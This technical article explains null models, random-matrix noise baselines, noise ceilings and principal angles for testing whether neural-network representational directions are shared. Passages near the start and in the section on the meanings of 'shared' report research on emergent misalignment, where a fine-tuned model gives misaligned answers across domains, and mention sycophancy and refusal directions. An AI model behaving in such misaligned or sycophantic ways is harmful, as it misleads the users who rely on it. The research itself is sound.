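# Null models for claims that neural networks share representational directions

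## What a claim of shared directions asserts

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from the numbers they compute internally. Researchers often represent a concept or a behaviour, such as rudeness or the month of the year, as a direction in the space of those numbers, and then compare directions. They report that two concepts, two languages, two fine-tuned versions of a model or two separately trained models "share" directions, usually citing overlaps far larger than chance would produce. A null model is a procedure that generates the overlaps to expect if the claimed sharing were absent. It defines "chance" in such a report, so the meaning of the claim depends on which null model is used.

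Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked why fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one field can make it misbehave in unrelated fields. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions for a "reckless speaker" in each of four domains, including code and sports, from one model before any such fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the four sets overlapped at 0.513 on average. Randomly oriented sets of the same size would average 0.00078, so the observed overlap is 657 times chance. Nadaf extracted directions for writing style in the same way, and these overlapped more across the four domains, at 0.801, so the persona overlap is unremarkable by that comparison.

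### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of numbers, which its layers then update. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token or one input. In transformers, the architecture of most current language models, researchers usually study the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of this sum as its input and adds its output back to the sum. The model in Nadaf's study has 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so at each layer every token corresponds to a point in a 5,120-dimensional space.

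A direction is a vector of length one in that space. Some concepts need more than one direction. In some models, for example, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, which requires two dimensions. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of k independent directions. In calculations, it is represented by an orthonormal basis, which is a set of k mutually perpendicular vectors of length one.

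Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can pass different information along the same residual stream by writing it to different subspaces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. The networks represented the five processes in orthogonal subspaces, although nothing in the training data marked the processes as separate. Overlap between two subspaces is therefore interesting, because a network can avoid it.

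### How researchers extract a direction

The simplest method is the difference of class means. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write as an evil character and as a harmless one. They discarded texts that a judge model rated as incoherent or out of character, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining texts. The persona vector is the mean activation under the evil prompt minus the mean under the harmless prompt. Dividing it by its length gives a direction.

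Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a collection of activations varies most, and the top k of them span a subspace. That subspace depends heavily on what is in the collection. Nadaf had the model process the same response twice, after a prompt that framed the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that framed the same speaker as careful. Nadaf then took the differences between the two activations over 12 such pairs of framings, and used a singular value decomposition (the matrix factorisation behind PCA) to find the top four directions for each domain. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) subtracts the mean before running PCA, so that the components reflect how the data vary and not a common offset.

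A linear probe is a weight vector w and a constant b, fitted so that w·h + b predicts a label from the activation h. The direction is w. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted pairs of probes to the sine and cosine of a sum that the model Llama-3.1-8B had to compute. Each pair spans a plane. A probe can find information in the activations that has no effect on the output.

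For that reason Feucht and colleagues also trained subspaces on the effect of an intervention, using a method with the name distributed alignment search. The network's weights stay frozen while the method learns a matrix R with k orthonormal columns. It takes the activation h₁ from one prompt and replaces the part inside the subspace with the corresponding part of the activation h₂ from another prompt:

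h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Training adjusts R so that the network gives the answer the swap should produce. If the subspace carries the input month, patching it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should yield December, two months after October. Patching an eight-dimensional subspace produced the expected answer on 93.4% of test pairs.

These methods optimise different quantities, and they need not return the same direction for the same concept.

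### Covariance and effective dimension

Activations do not fill their space evenly. The activation covariance is a matrix that records how the coordinates vary together: the entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of coordinates i and j from their means. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud of activations, the same ones that PCA finds in centred data, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

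participation ratio = (sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

For a three-dimensional cloud with variances 8, 1 and 1, the square of the sum is 10² = 100 and the sum of the squares is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66. The ratio is 100/66, so the cloud has about 1.5 effective dimensions. Three equal variances would give 3, and a cloud along a single line would give 1. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of rank. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio equals n, and shrinking one of the n moves it to between n − 1 and n.

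Variance in real networks can be spread far more unequally than in this example. In the transformers of Shai and colleagues, about 10 of the residual stream's 120 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. This inequality, called anisotropy, makes unrelated directions more likely to align.

### One set of coordinates or two

Comparing two subspaces directly requires that they share the same coordinates. Two concepts at the same layer of one model meet this condition. A model and its fine-tuned descendant also meet it, to a good approximation, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and added them to the residual stream of the post-trained version. The vectors still pushed its behaviour toward the intended trait, although the earliest usable ones had a cosine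 of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining. When two subspaces share coordinates, a researcher can multiply their bases together to obtain the principal angles, which are the ordered angles between the subspaces.

Two networks that started from different random weights have no such common frame. Elhage and colleagues explain why. If we rotate every vector in the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it to match, the rotations cancel. Every direction in the stream has moved, but the network behaves exactly as before, apart from details of the normalisation layers. However, Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that single coordinates have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. This makes some axes unusual within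 a network, but it does not match the axes of one network to those of another. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) likewise treats the coordinate systems of independently trained models as incompatible, even where the models' representations have much the same internal structure.

Two separately trained networks can have their inputs in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Both networks process the same n inputs, which gives two tables of activations, X and Y, with n rows each and possibly different numbers of columns. Row i in both tables belongs to the same input. Canonical correlation analysis and centred kernel alignment, two widely used similarity measures, compare such paired tables, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) interprets them as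 attempts to make the comparison depend less on the choice of coordinates. A claim that separately trained networks share directions is therefore about how inputs relate to one another, and the evidence for it comes from the pairing of the rows.

### What "chance" has to specify

A null hypothesis is the statement that the claimed relationship is absent. The null distribution is the distribution of scores that would arise if that statement were true. Researchers commonly build it by simulation, with a null model that generates K artificial comparisons and a score for each. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one, given the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the test. Gröger and colleagues estimate it as

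p = (1 + m) / (K + 1)

where m is the number of null scores that equal or exceed the observed score. If none of 320 null scores does, p is 1/321, or about 0.003. That is also the smallest value that 320 draws can give.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions are true. A p-value of 0.003 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.3% probability of being true. In a simulated test, the other assumptions are built into the code that generates the artificial data. *Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains*, a neuroscience paper on groups of cells that fire together, notes that the generating procedure thus implicitly represents the null hypothesis. If the procedure is too restricted, a significant result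 may reflect some unrelated property of the real data that the artificial data lacked.

A statement about chance is therefore incomplete without a description of what the null model holds fixed and what it randomises. Gröger and colleagues hold X fixed and shuffle the rows of Y, which preserves each network's geometry and removes only the correspondence between inputs.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* how much this choice can matter within a single model. They extracted a direction against sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts) from 128 pairs of activations in Qwen3-14B and generated 320 null directions in each of three ways. The last two columns describe the cosines between these null directions and the real one.

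| Null directions | Held fixed | Randomised | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Length only | Orientation in the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the PCA subspace | The eight directions of largest variance | Orientation among those eight | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | The pairs and the averaging of their differences | Which member of each pair counts as positive | 0.577 | 25.3% |

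Suppose another direction in this model has a cosine of 0.5 with the real one. No isotropic draw came close to 0.5, while a quarter of the sign-randomised draws reached it. Neither figure is the true level of chance. The sign-randomised null is stricter, but that does not automatically make it better. Luo and colleagues note that null directions this close to the real direction limit what the test can distinguish.

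### Four meanings of "shared"

The word "shared" covers at least four claims in this literature, and each of them needs a different comparison.

The weakest claim is that two subspaces overlap more than arbitrary directions do. It calls for a uniform null, which draws subspaces with every orientation equally likely. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) applies this standard by counting a cosine between a text vector and an image vector as above baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 0.031. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares probe subspaces in 4,096 dimensions with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same sizes, and Feucht and colleagues also use 1,000 random pairs for the overlap between their trained subspaces. This standard is so easy to meet that an overlap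 can exceed it and still be low for other purposes. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.19 to 0.34 between ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment, political leaning and depression, while random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap at about 0.002. The paper still calls its overlaps low, because its test is whether removing one concept would leave the others largely intact.

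A stronger claim is that the overlap exceeds what is typical of directions in these particular activations. The null model must then reproduce the activation covariance, so that its directions align with the high-variance axes as much as real ones do. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* tested for rotating patterns of brain activity by comparing real recordings with artificial ones that had the same means and correlations, because a large enough dataset will contain many patterns by chance.

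Researchers may instead mean that two directions overlap more than directions for other concepts extracted by the same method. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a speech model, separately from each half of a set of ten speakers. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half and 0.60 with the surprise direction. For happiness, the corresponding cosines were 0.60 with happiness and 0.59 with surprise. A cosine of 0.6 would be significant under any uniform null, but in this model it barely distinguishes one high-arousal emotion from another. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion.

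The choice of reference concepts is open to dispute. Nadaf objects that style is a poor reference for persona because formal and casual language differ in much the same way in medicine as in code, so style will score high for that reason alone. Nadaf prefers to test whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. In that test, the overlap was 0.182, well above the random level of 0.0016 but well below the 0.513 that persona reached across domains.

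Finally, "shared" can mean that the same computation uses the directions in both cases. Measuring angles cannot establish this, so researchers have to compare the effects of interventions. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from addition prompts such as "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered February, which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Setting 28 neurons in one layer to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and nearly all the neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours were among those 28. Geometry can also mislead, because probes in the same study recovered a clear circle of weekdays at the position of the input word but found none at the layer and position where the model combined the inputs.

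Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the rest. Nadaf's persona subspaces overlap 657 times as much as the uniform null predicts, but a permutation test did not find that they overlap more than style subspaces do. Nadaf also tested whether the model uses the persona subspace. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. This result is limited, however, because the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning data taught.

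## Deciding how many directions the data support

Nadaf computed the four directions for each reckless persona from only twelve differences between activations. PCA returns up to twelve directions from twelve vectors, whether each reflects the persona or an accident of the sample. Before comparing subspaces, a researcher must therefore establish how many directions the data support (the number k) and how precisely the data determine them. If the estimates are imprecise, they will overlap only partly even when the true subspaces are identical.

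### The eigenvalues of pure noise

Suppose that activations had no structure at all, so that each of n samples consisted of d independent random numbers with mean zero and the same variance s². This is white noise. Its true covariance has d equal eigenvalues, all of size s². A researcher only has the sample covariance, computed from the n samples, and its eigenvalues are far from equal. The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, describes how they spread when d and n are both large. Write γ for d/n. The non-zero eigenvalues fill the interval from λ₋ = s²(1 − √γ)² to λ₊ = s²(1 + √γ)², with density

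ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγs²λ)

If the number of dimensions d is larger than the number of samples n, a fraction 1 − n/d of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n samples cannot vary in more than n dimensions. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) state that the Marchenko-Pastur distribution requires the matrix entries to be independent and identically distributed, with a finite fourth moment.

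For 2,000 samples of pure noise in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, γ is 2.048 and its square root is 1.431. Of the sample eigenvalues, 2,096 are zero. The other 2,000 account for all the variance, so they average about 2 s², and they range from 0.19 s² to 5.9 s². The top principal component therefore appears to have almost six times the variance that any direction really has.

Such a spectrum is easy to misread. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, plot the eigenvalues for 1,000 samples of 500-dimensional white noise and remark that someone could mistake them for evidence of low-dimensional structure. The zeros can also mislead. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) collected activations over 200 prompts, in one case with 4,096 dimensions, and interpreted the long run of near-zero singular values as a huge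 "semantically inert" part of the space. The drop after the first 50 to 140 dimensions is a property of the activations, but 200 prompts would leave at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions with no variance even if the activations were white noise.

### When a real direction stands out

Now add one real direction u to the noise. Set s² to 1, and let the true variance along u be ℓ, which is larger than 1. Random matrix theorists call this a spike. Bandeira and colleagues show when it becomes visible. For large d, a sample eigenvalue λ can lie above the noise interval only if it satisfies

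average of λᵢ / (λ − λᵢ) = 1 / (ℓ − 1)

where the average runs over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the pure noise. The left side shrinks as λ moves up and away from the noise, so it is largest at the upper edge, where it equals 1/√γ. If 1/(ℓ − 1) is larger than that, the equation has no solution and no eigenvalue separates from the noise. The condition for detection is therefore

ℓ > 1 + √γ

With 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the threshold is 1.71. In the book's simulations, a spike of 2.5 produced a clear outlier, while a spike of 1.5 left a histogram that looked just like noise.

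Above the threshold, the sample eigenvalue settles near ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), which is always too high. The estimated direction is also wrong by a predictable amount. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives the squared cosine between the true direction and the top principal component:

cos² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

Below the threshold, the squared cosine is zero in the limit of large d, and the top component carries no information about u.

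For 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the threshold is 2.43. A direction with five times the noise variance is well above it and gives a sample eigenvalue of 7.6. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is (1 − 0.128)/(1 + 0.512), or about 0.58, so they are about 41 degrees apart.

Suppose two researchers each estimate this direction from their own 2,000 samples. Each estimate has a cosine of √0.58 = 0.76 with u, and the rest points in a random direction perpendicular to u. In thousands of dimensions the two random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they add almost nothing to the cosine between the estimates. That cosine is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58 (ignoring the sign, which PCA leaves arbitrary). The overlap score of two single directions is their squared cosine, so complete sharing would give a score of about 0.33 here. This is the noise ceiling, the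 overlap that two independent estimates of the same subspace reach.

The formulas give the following values for a spike of ℓ = 5 in 4,096 dimensions.

| Samples in each set | Upper edge of the noise | Sample eigenvalue of the spike | Cosine between two estimates | Noise ceiling (squared cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25.5 | Hidden in the noise | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
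| 2,000 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Detecting that a direction exists takes far fewer samples than locating it. At 500 samples, the spike is detectable, but two estimates of its direction barely agree.

An eigenvalue above the noise edge is evidence of structure in one dataset. It says nothing about sharing between two, because each dataset can have ten such eigenvalues while the two sets of directions are orthogonal. (Random matrix theory has separate baselines for correlations between two paired datasets.)

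### Why the law misleads on real activations

The number of eigenvalues above the edge is an unreliable estimate of k, because s² is unknown in real activations and activations violate all the assumptions behind the edge. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) uses the edge to compress networks. It keeps the part of each layer defined by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above the edge, then retrains the network to restore its accuracy. This method removed about 80% of the parameters of BERT-base, a small language model, and slightly improved its accuracy on classification tasks. Ettori sets s² from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues and treats the quantile as a tunable parameter. That is reasonable for compression, where accuracy shows whether the setting worked, but there is no such check on a count of shared directions.

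The noise is not white. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the eigenvalues of language-model activations follow a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i raised to a negative power. Suppose that the i-th of 4,096 true eigenvalues is proportional to 1/i, and a researcher sets s² to the mean eigenvalue. With 2,000 samples, the edge is 5.9 times the mean, and about 77 of the true eigenvalues exceed it. With unlimited samples, the edge falls to the mean, and 460 exceed it. The spectrum declines smoothly from the first direction to the last, so neither number marks a boundary in it.

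Samples are not independent either, because neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations. In the extreme case where the 2,000 samples are 200 distinct activations, each repeated ten times, the sample covariance is the same as for 200 samples. The noise then reaches 30.5 s² instead of 5.9 s², and the spike of ℓ = 5 is no longer detectable. Real correlations are weaker but also raise the noise. Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, show that correlation over time lengthens the upper tail of the noise eigenvalues. If the correlation decays slowly enough, as a power of the time lag with an exponent of 1/2 or less, the largest noise eigenvalue grows without limit. This problem should be acute for Ettori's monitoring method, which tracks a model's eigenvalues while it generates text, because it uses windows of 30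 consecutive tokens.

A safer sample size is the number of independent texts. *EpiKV* (2026), a paper on reducing language models' memory use, counts reasoning traces instead of the tokens in them when it calculates correlations. One set of mathematics problems had an effective sample size of 72 and a standard error of 0.118. Another had 11 traces and a standard error of 0.301, so the paper did not use it to make claims about single layers.

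Activations also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. According to *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (2016), the largest noise eigenvalue converges to the Marchenko–Pastur edge if the fourth moment of the entries is finite. *The Spurious Factor Dilemma* (2025) proves that heavy-tailed noise can produce outlying eigenvalues that don't correspond to any real direction.

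The most extreme values in language models, called massive activations, occur in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in ten models and found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so dropping the first token is worth trying but does not always work.

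An eigenvalue below the edge could also reflect either noise or a real direction. In the worked example, a real direction with twice the noise variance would stay hidden. Berlyand and colleagues fitted the law to the weights of an image model and found that 99.73% of the spectrum lay within the fitted noise interval in one layer, but only 73% in another. They do not assume that everything below the edge is noise. At high levels of pruning, the model lost more accuracy when they removed the part below the edge directly than when they used the fit only to decide how much to prune from each layer.

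### Replacing the white-noise assumption

There are versions of the law that drop some of these assumptions. If the true eigenvalues ν are known, the distribution of the sample eigenvalues follows from a function G(z) that satisfies

G(z) = average over ν of 1 / (z − ν(1 − γ + γzG(z)))

Baron explains how to recover the eigenvalue density from G. Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław extend the calculation to correlated samples in *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*. Fleig (2026) derives the density for a model whose spectrum follows a power law in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*. These results are hard to use in practice because they require the true spectrum, the correlations between samples, or a model of how the data arose. A researcher who wants to know k does not have the true spectrum and would have to estimate it from the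 same activations.

Parallel analysis avoids the formula by generating the noise from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the procedure, which Horn introduced in 1965. The researcher simulates independent data with uncorrelated coordinates that keep their original variances, and records the eigenvalues. The first component counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated first eigenvalues. If it does, the researcher compares the second component's eigenvalue with the simulated second eigenvalues in the same way, and continues until a component fails. A popular later version instead takes a table of activations, with one row per sample and one column per coordinate, and permutes each column independently. This preserves each coordinate's exact distribution, including any heavy tail, but removes its relationship to the other coordinates.

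Parallel analysis has a good record on small datasets. In a comparison of five methods that Zwick and Velicer published in 1986, about 65% of its errors were overestimates of k. In large datasets it can also miss components. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that under certain conditions the shuffling method reliably selects the large components but not the smaller ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) attributes this to shadowing. A strong component adds variance to the columns, and shuffling preserves that variance, so the simulated noise is too large.

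Massive activations make shadowing severe. If one component holds 97% of the variance and contributes equally to all 4,096 coordinates, every column has 33 times its ordinary variance, and the edge of the shuffled noise rises from 5.9 to about 197. A second component with 100 times the noise variance would then fail the test. Massive activations look more like a dominant component that lies almost entirely in one coordinate. Shuffling that column leaves its variance intact, so the shuffled data have nearly the same top eigenvalue as the real data, and the procedure may stop at k = 0. The usual remedy is to remove each accepted component from the data before testing the next. For activations, it makes sense to remove the massive component before testing anything.

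Unequal noise can also cause problems for shuffling. Some tokens have much longer activation vectors than others, and shuffling a column spreads their large values across all the rows. In an example from *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), the data contained one real component and noise of unequal variance, and shuffling selected eleven components. The paper's alternative multiplies each entry by +1 or −1 at random. Every entry keeps its position and size, so noisy rows remain noisy, but the signs no longer agree across coordinates, so the real component disappears.

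Shuffling and sign flips do not preserve the correlation between neighbouring tokens. Both methods generate noise with n independent rows, so the edge they produce is too low if the real rows are correlated. Using one token per text, or one average per text, removes most of the problem.

### Measuring the noise ceiling by splitting the data

Splitting the data in half estimates precision without a formula for the noise. The researcher divides the texts at random into two halves, runs the whole extraction on each half, measures the overlap between the two results, and averages over many random splits. The units divided between the halves have to be independent. If tokens from one text fall into both halves, the halves share that text's peculiarities and the ceiling comes out too high. In the study of emotions in a speech model, the halves contained different speakers, so the cosine of 0.65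 for anger also reflects variation between speakers.

Each half contains fewer samples than the full dataset, so its estimate is noisier. For ordinary correlations, researchers adjust for this with the Spearman–Brown formula,

r(full) = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes this as one of two common methods in neuroscience. The other estimates the noise variance from the spread between repeated trials, divides it by the number of trials, and subtracts it from the variance of the average. Both assume that each recording is a fixed signal plus independent noise.

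The correction is only approximate for PCA directions. In the worked example, splitting 2,000 samples into halves of 1,000 would give two estimates with a cosine of 0.37. Spearman–Brown corrects this to 0.54, while the exact value for two sets of 2,000 is 0.58. With 500 samples, the correction fails because each half of 250 falls below the detection threshold. The cosine between the halves is then near zero, even though the full set contains some information about the direction.

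Differences of class means behave better. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected cosine between two halves as

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of examples per class before splitting and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation per coordinate. (The paper calls this expected value a noise floor. It is the average agreement between two estimates of the same direction, so it corresponds to the noise ceiling described above.) Applying Spearman–Brown to the formula replaces the 4 with a 2, which is the correct result for two full sets. Unlike the Marchenko–Pastur edge, the formula does not need white noise, because to a first approximation only the total variance matters.

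Varshney tested the formula in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. ρ was between 33 and 61, and the cosine between halves was 0.979 to 0.994 depending on the layer, within 0.0008 of the prediction. These ceilings are far higher than in the PCA example because the method uses class labels to find the direction and because harmful and harmless prompts differ a great deal. The ceilings will be lower for subtler concepts.

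A high ceiling makes high cosines less informative. An earlier paper reported a cosine of 0.996 between a model's refusal directions before and after quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits), but did not report n for this figure. Varshney calculates that if ρ is the same in that model as in Qwen, the ceiling would be 0.958 for 100 prompts per class and 0.996 for 1,024. With 1,024 prompts per class, two samples from an unchanged model would therefore also give a cosine of 0.996.

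Varshney's comparison of quantized models with the original shows how to use a measured ceiling. With 89 prompts per class, the direction in the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.965 with the original direction. Directions estimated from two halves of the prompts within the 4-bit model agreed at 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over random splits, so the direction had moved by more than sampling error would explain. With 8-bit quantization the cosine with the original was 0.9999, well above the ceiling of 0.983. This is possible because both directions were estimated from the same prompts and so contain the same sampling errors. A ceiling from independent halves is too low for such comparisons, and shared errors can raise the overlap between two estimates even when the network shares no directions.

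If the errors are independent, they can be corrected for. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the classical relation for correlations, in which the observed value equals the true value multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. The same holds approximately for cosines. Two directions with a true cosine of 0.8, each with a reliability of 0.58, would show an observed cosine of about 0.46. The paper used this relation to support its finding that changes in accuracy on each question caused by irrelevant text had correlations near zero between eight language models. On one benchmark the corrected reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so noise could not have hidden a substantial correlation. However, recovering the true value means dividing the observed value by √(r₁r₂), which is risky when the reliabilities are small because a slight error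 in them changes the answer a lot.

Neuroscientists use split data to set a reference level for comparing whole subspaces. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, studied four people with paralysis who controlled a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. They compared brain activity while the cursor approached the target with activity while it moved away. Their alignment index measures how much of one dataset's variance the top ten principal components of the other capture, as a fraction of the most that any ten directions could capture. They calculated this fraction, swapped the datasets to calculate it again, and averaged the two results. To set the reference level, they joined the two datasets, cut the result into 40 equal chunks, divided the chunks equally between two new datasets and computed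 the index again. Using whole chunks kept neighbouring time points together.

The paper calls this level chance, but it serves as a noise ceiling because it is the alignment expected if the two conditions did not differ. The study plots the level for each participant but gives no single figure. Alignment between correct and erroneous control was significantly below this level in three of the four participants (p = 0.065 in the fourth). Alignment between activity just before an error and activity during the error was not significantly below it in three of the four. That result is compatible with a common subspace but does not establish one, since a small difference might have gone undetected.

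### Choosing k

The most common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. In language models, the result depends mainly on whether massive activations are present. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with very large activations in their middle layers needed only one or two components there to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds. Qwen2.5-1.5B, in the first group, had activations of around 8,000, while those of Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. Such a rule can miss much of the variance outside the first principal component. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a small number of learned directions, on Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstructions explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component.

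Large variance is also a poor guide to which directions the model uses. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of largest variance from the final representations of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy was 15.5%, and with the top fifty it was 30.8%. A subspace of the top ten components would have been easy to estimate and compare, but it would have left out most of what the task required.

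The value of k also changes the overlap directly. Suppose that two datasets share exactly four directions, each with ℓ = 5, and that everything else is white noise, again with 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 samples per dataset. The expected overlap scores are approximately these:

| Directions kept (k) | Overlap score | k × overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
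| 8 | 0.17 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.4 |

With k below four, the score is low because the four directions have equal variance, and PCA picks an arbitrary mixture of them in each dataset. Above four, the additional directions are noise and lower the average. The true amount of sharing is the same in every row, yet the highest score is almost five times the lowest. The last column nearly stops growing once k reaches four, which suggests choosing k by comparing two halves of a single dataset and stopping where further directions no longer add to the total. This test only finds directions that the data determine well. A massive activation can pass it perfectly and still be unrelated to the concept under study.

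A researcher who tries several values of k and reports the one with the highest overlap will exaggerate the sharing. The simplest protection is to fix k before computing any overlap between the two datasets, using parallel analysis or split halves on separate data. Alternatively, the researcher can report the overlap for a range of k, recomputing the null model and the noise ceiling at each value. Gontier and colleagues took a version of this approach, using ten components and reporting that other numbers gave similar results. If the claim rests on the best k in the range, the null model should be built the same way, by taking each artificial comparison's most extreme result over all k, measured relative to what is typical for that k.

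## Measuring overlap and comparing it with uniformly random subspaces

After a researcher chooses how many directions to keep, each dataset yields a basis for a subspace of the same d-dimensional space. One basis has k vectors and the other has m, with k no larger than m. The principal angles describe how the two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, which gives k angles in total. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*, notes that the angles are unique, although more than one choice of directions may attain them.

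### Computing the angles

The calculation has three steps:

1. Orthonormalise each basis, for example with a QR decomposition. This gives matrices A and B with orthonormal columns.
2. Multiply them to get AᵀB, a k × m table of cosines between basis vectors.
3. Take the singular values of AᵀB. In descending order, they are the cosines of the principal angles.

The overlap score is the mean of the k squared cosines. It also equals the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, divided by k, so a researcher who only wants the score doesn't need to compute the individual cosines.

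For example, suppose that in four dimensions one subspace is spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). To make these vectors perpendicular, we subtract from the second its component along the first, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). The other subspace is spanned by (4, 3, 3, 4) and (4, −3, 3, −4), which are already perpendicular, so we only divide each by its length, √50. The rows of AᵀB are then (4, 4)/√50 and (3, −3)/√50. Because these rows are perpendicular, their lengths, 0.8 and 0.6, are the singular values. The principal angles are 36.9° and 53.1°, and the overlap score is (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5.

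The subspaces in this example contain directions with a cosine of 0.8, but comparing basis vectors one by one would miss this because no pair has a cosine above 0.57. If we skipped the orthonormalisation and only rescaled (1, 1, 0, 0) to length one, the largest singular value would be 1.01, which cannot be a cosine, and the score would rise to 0.57 because part of the first direction would count twice.

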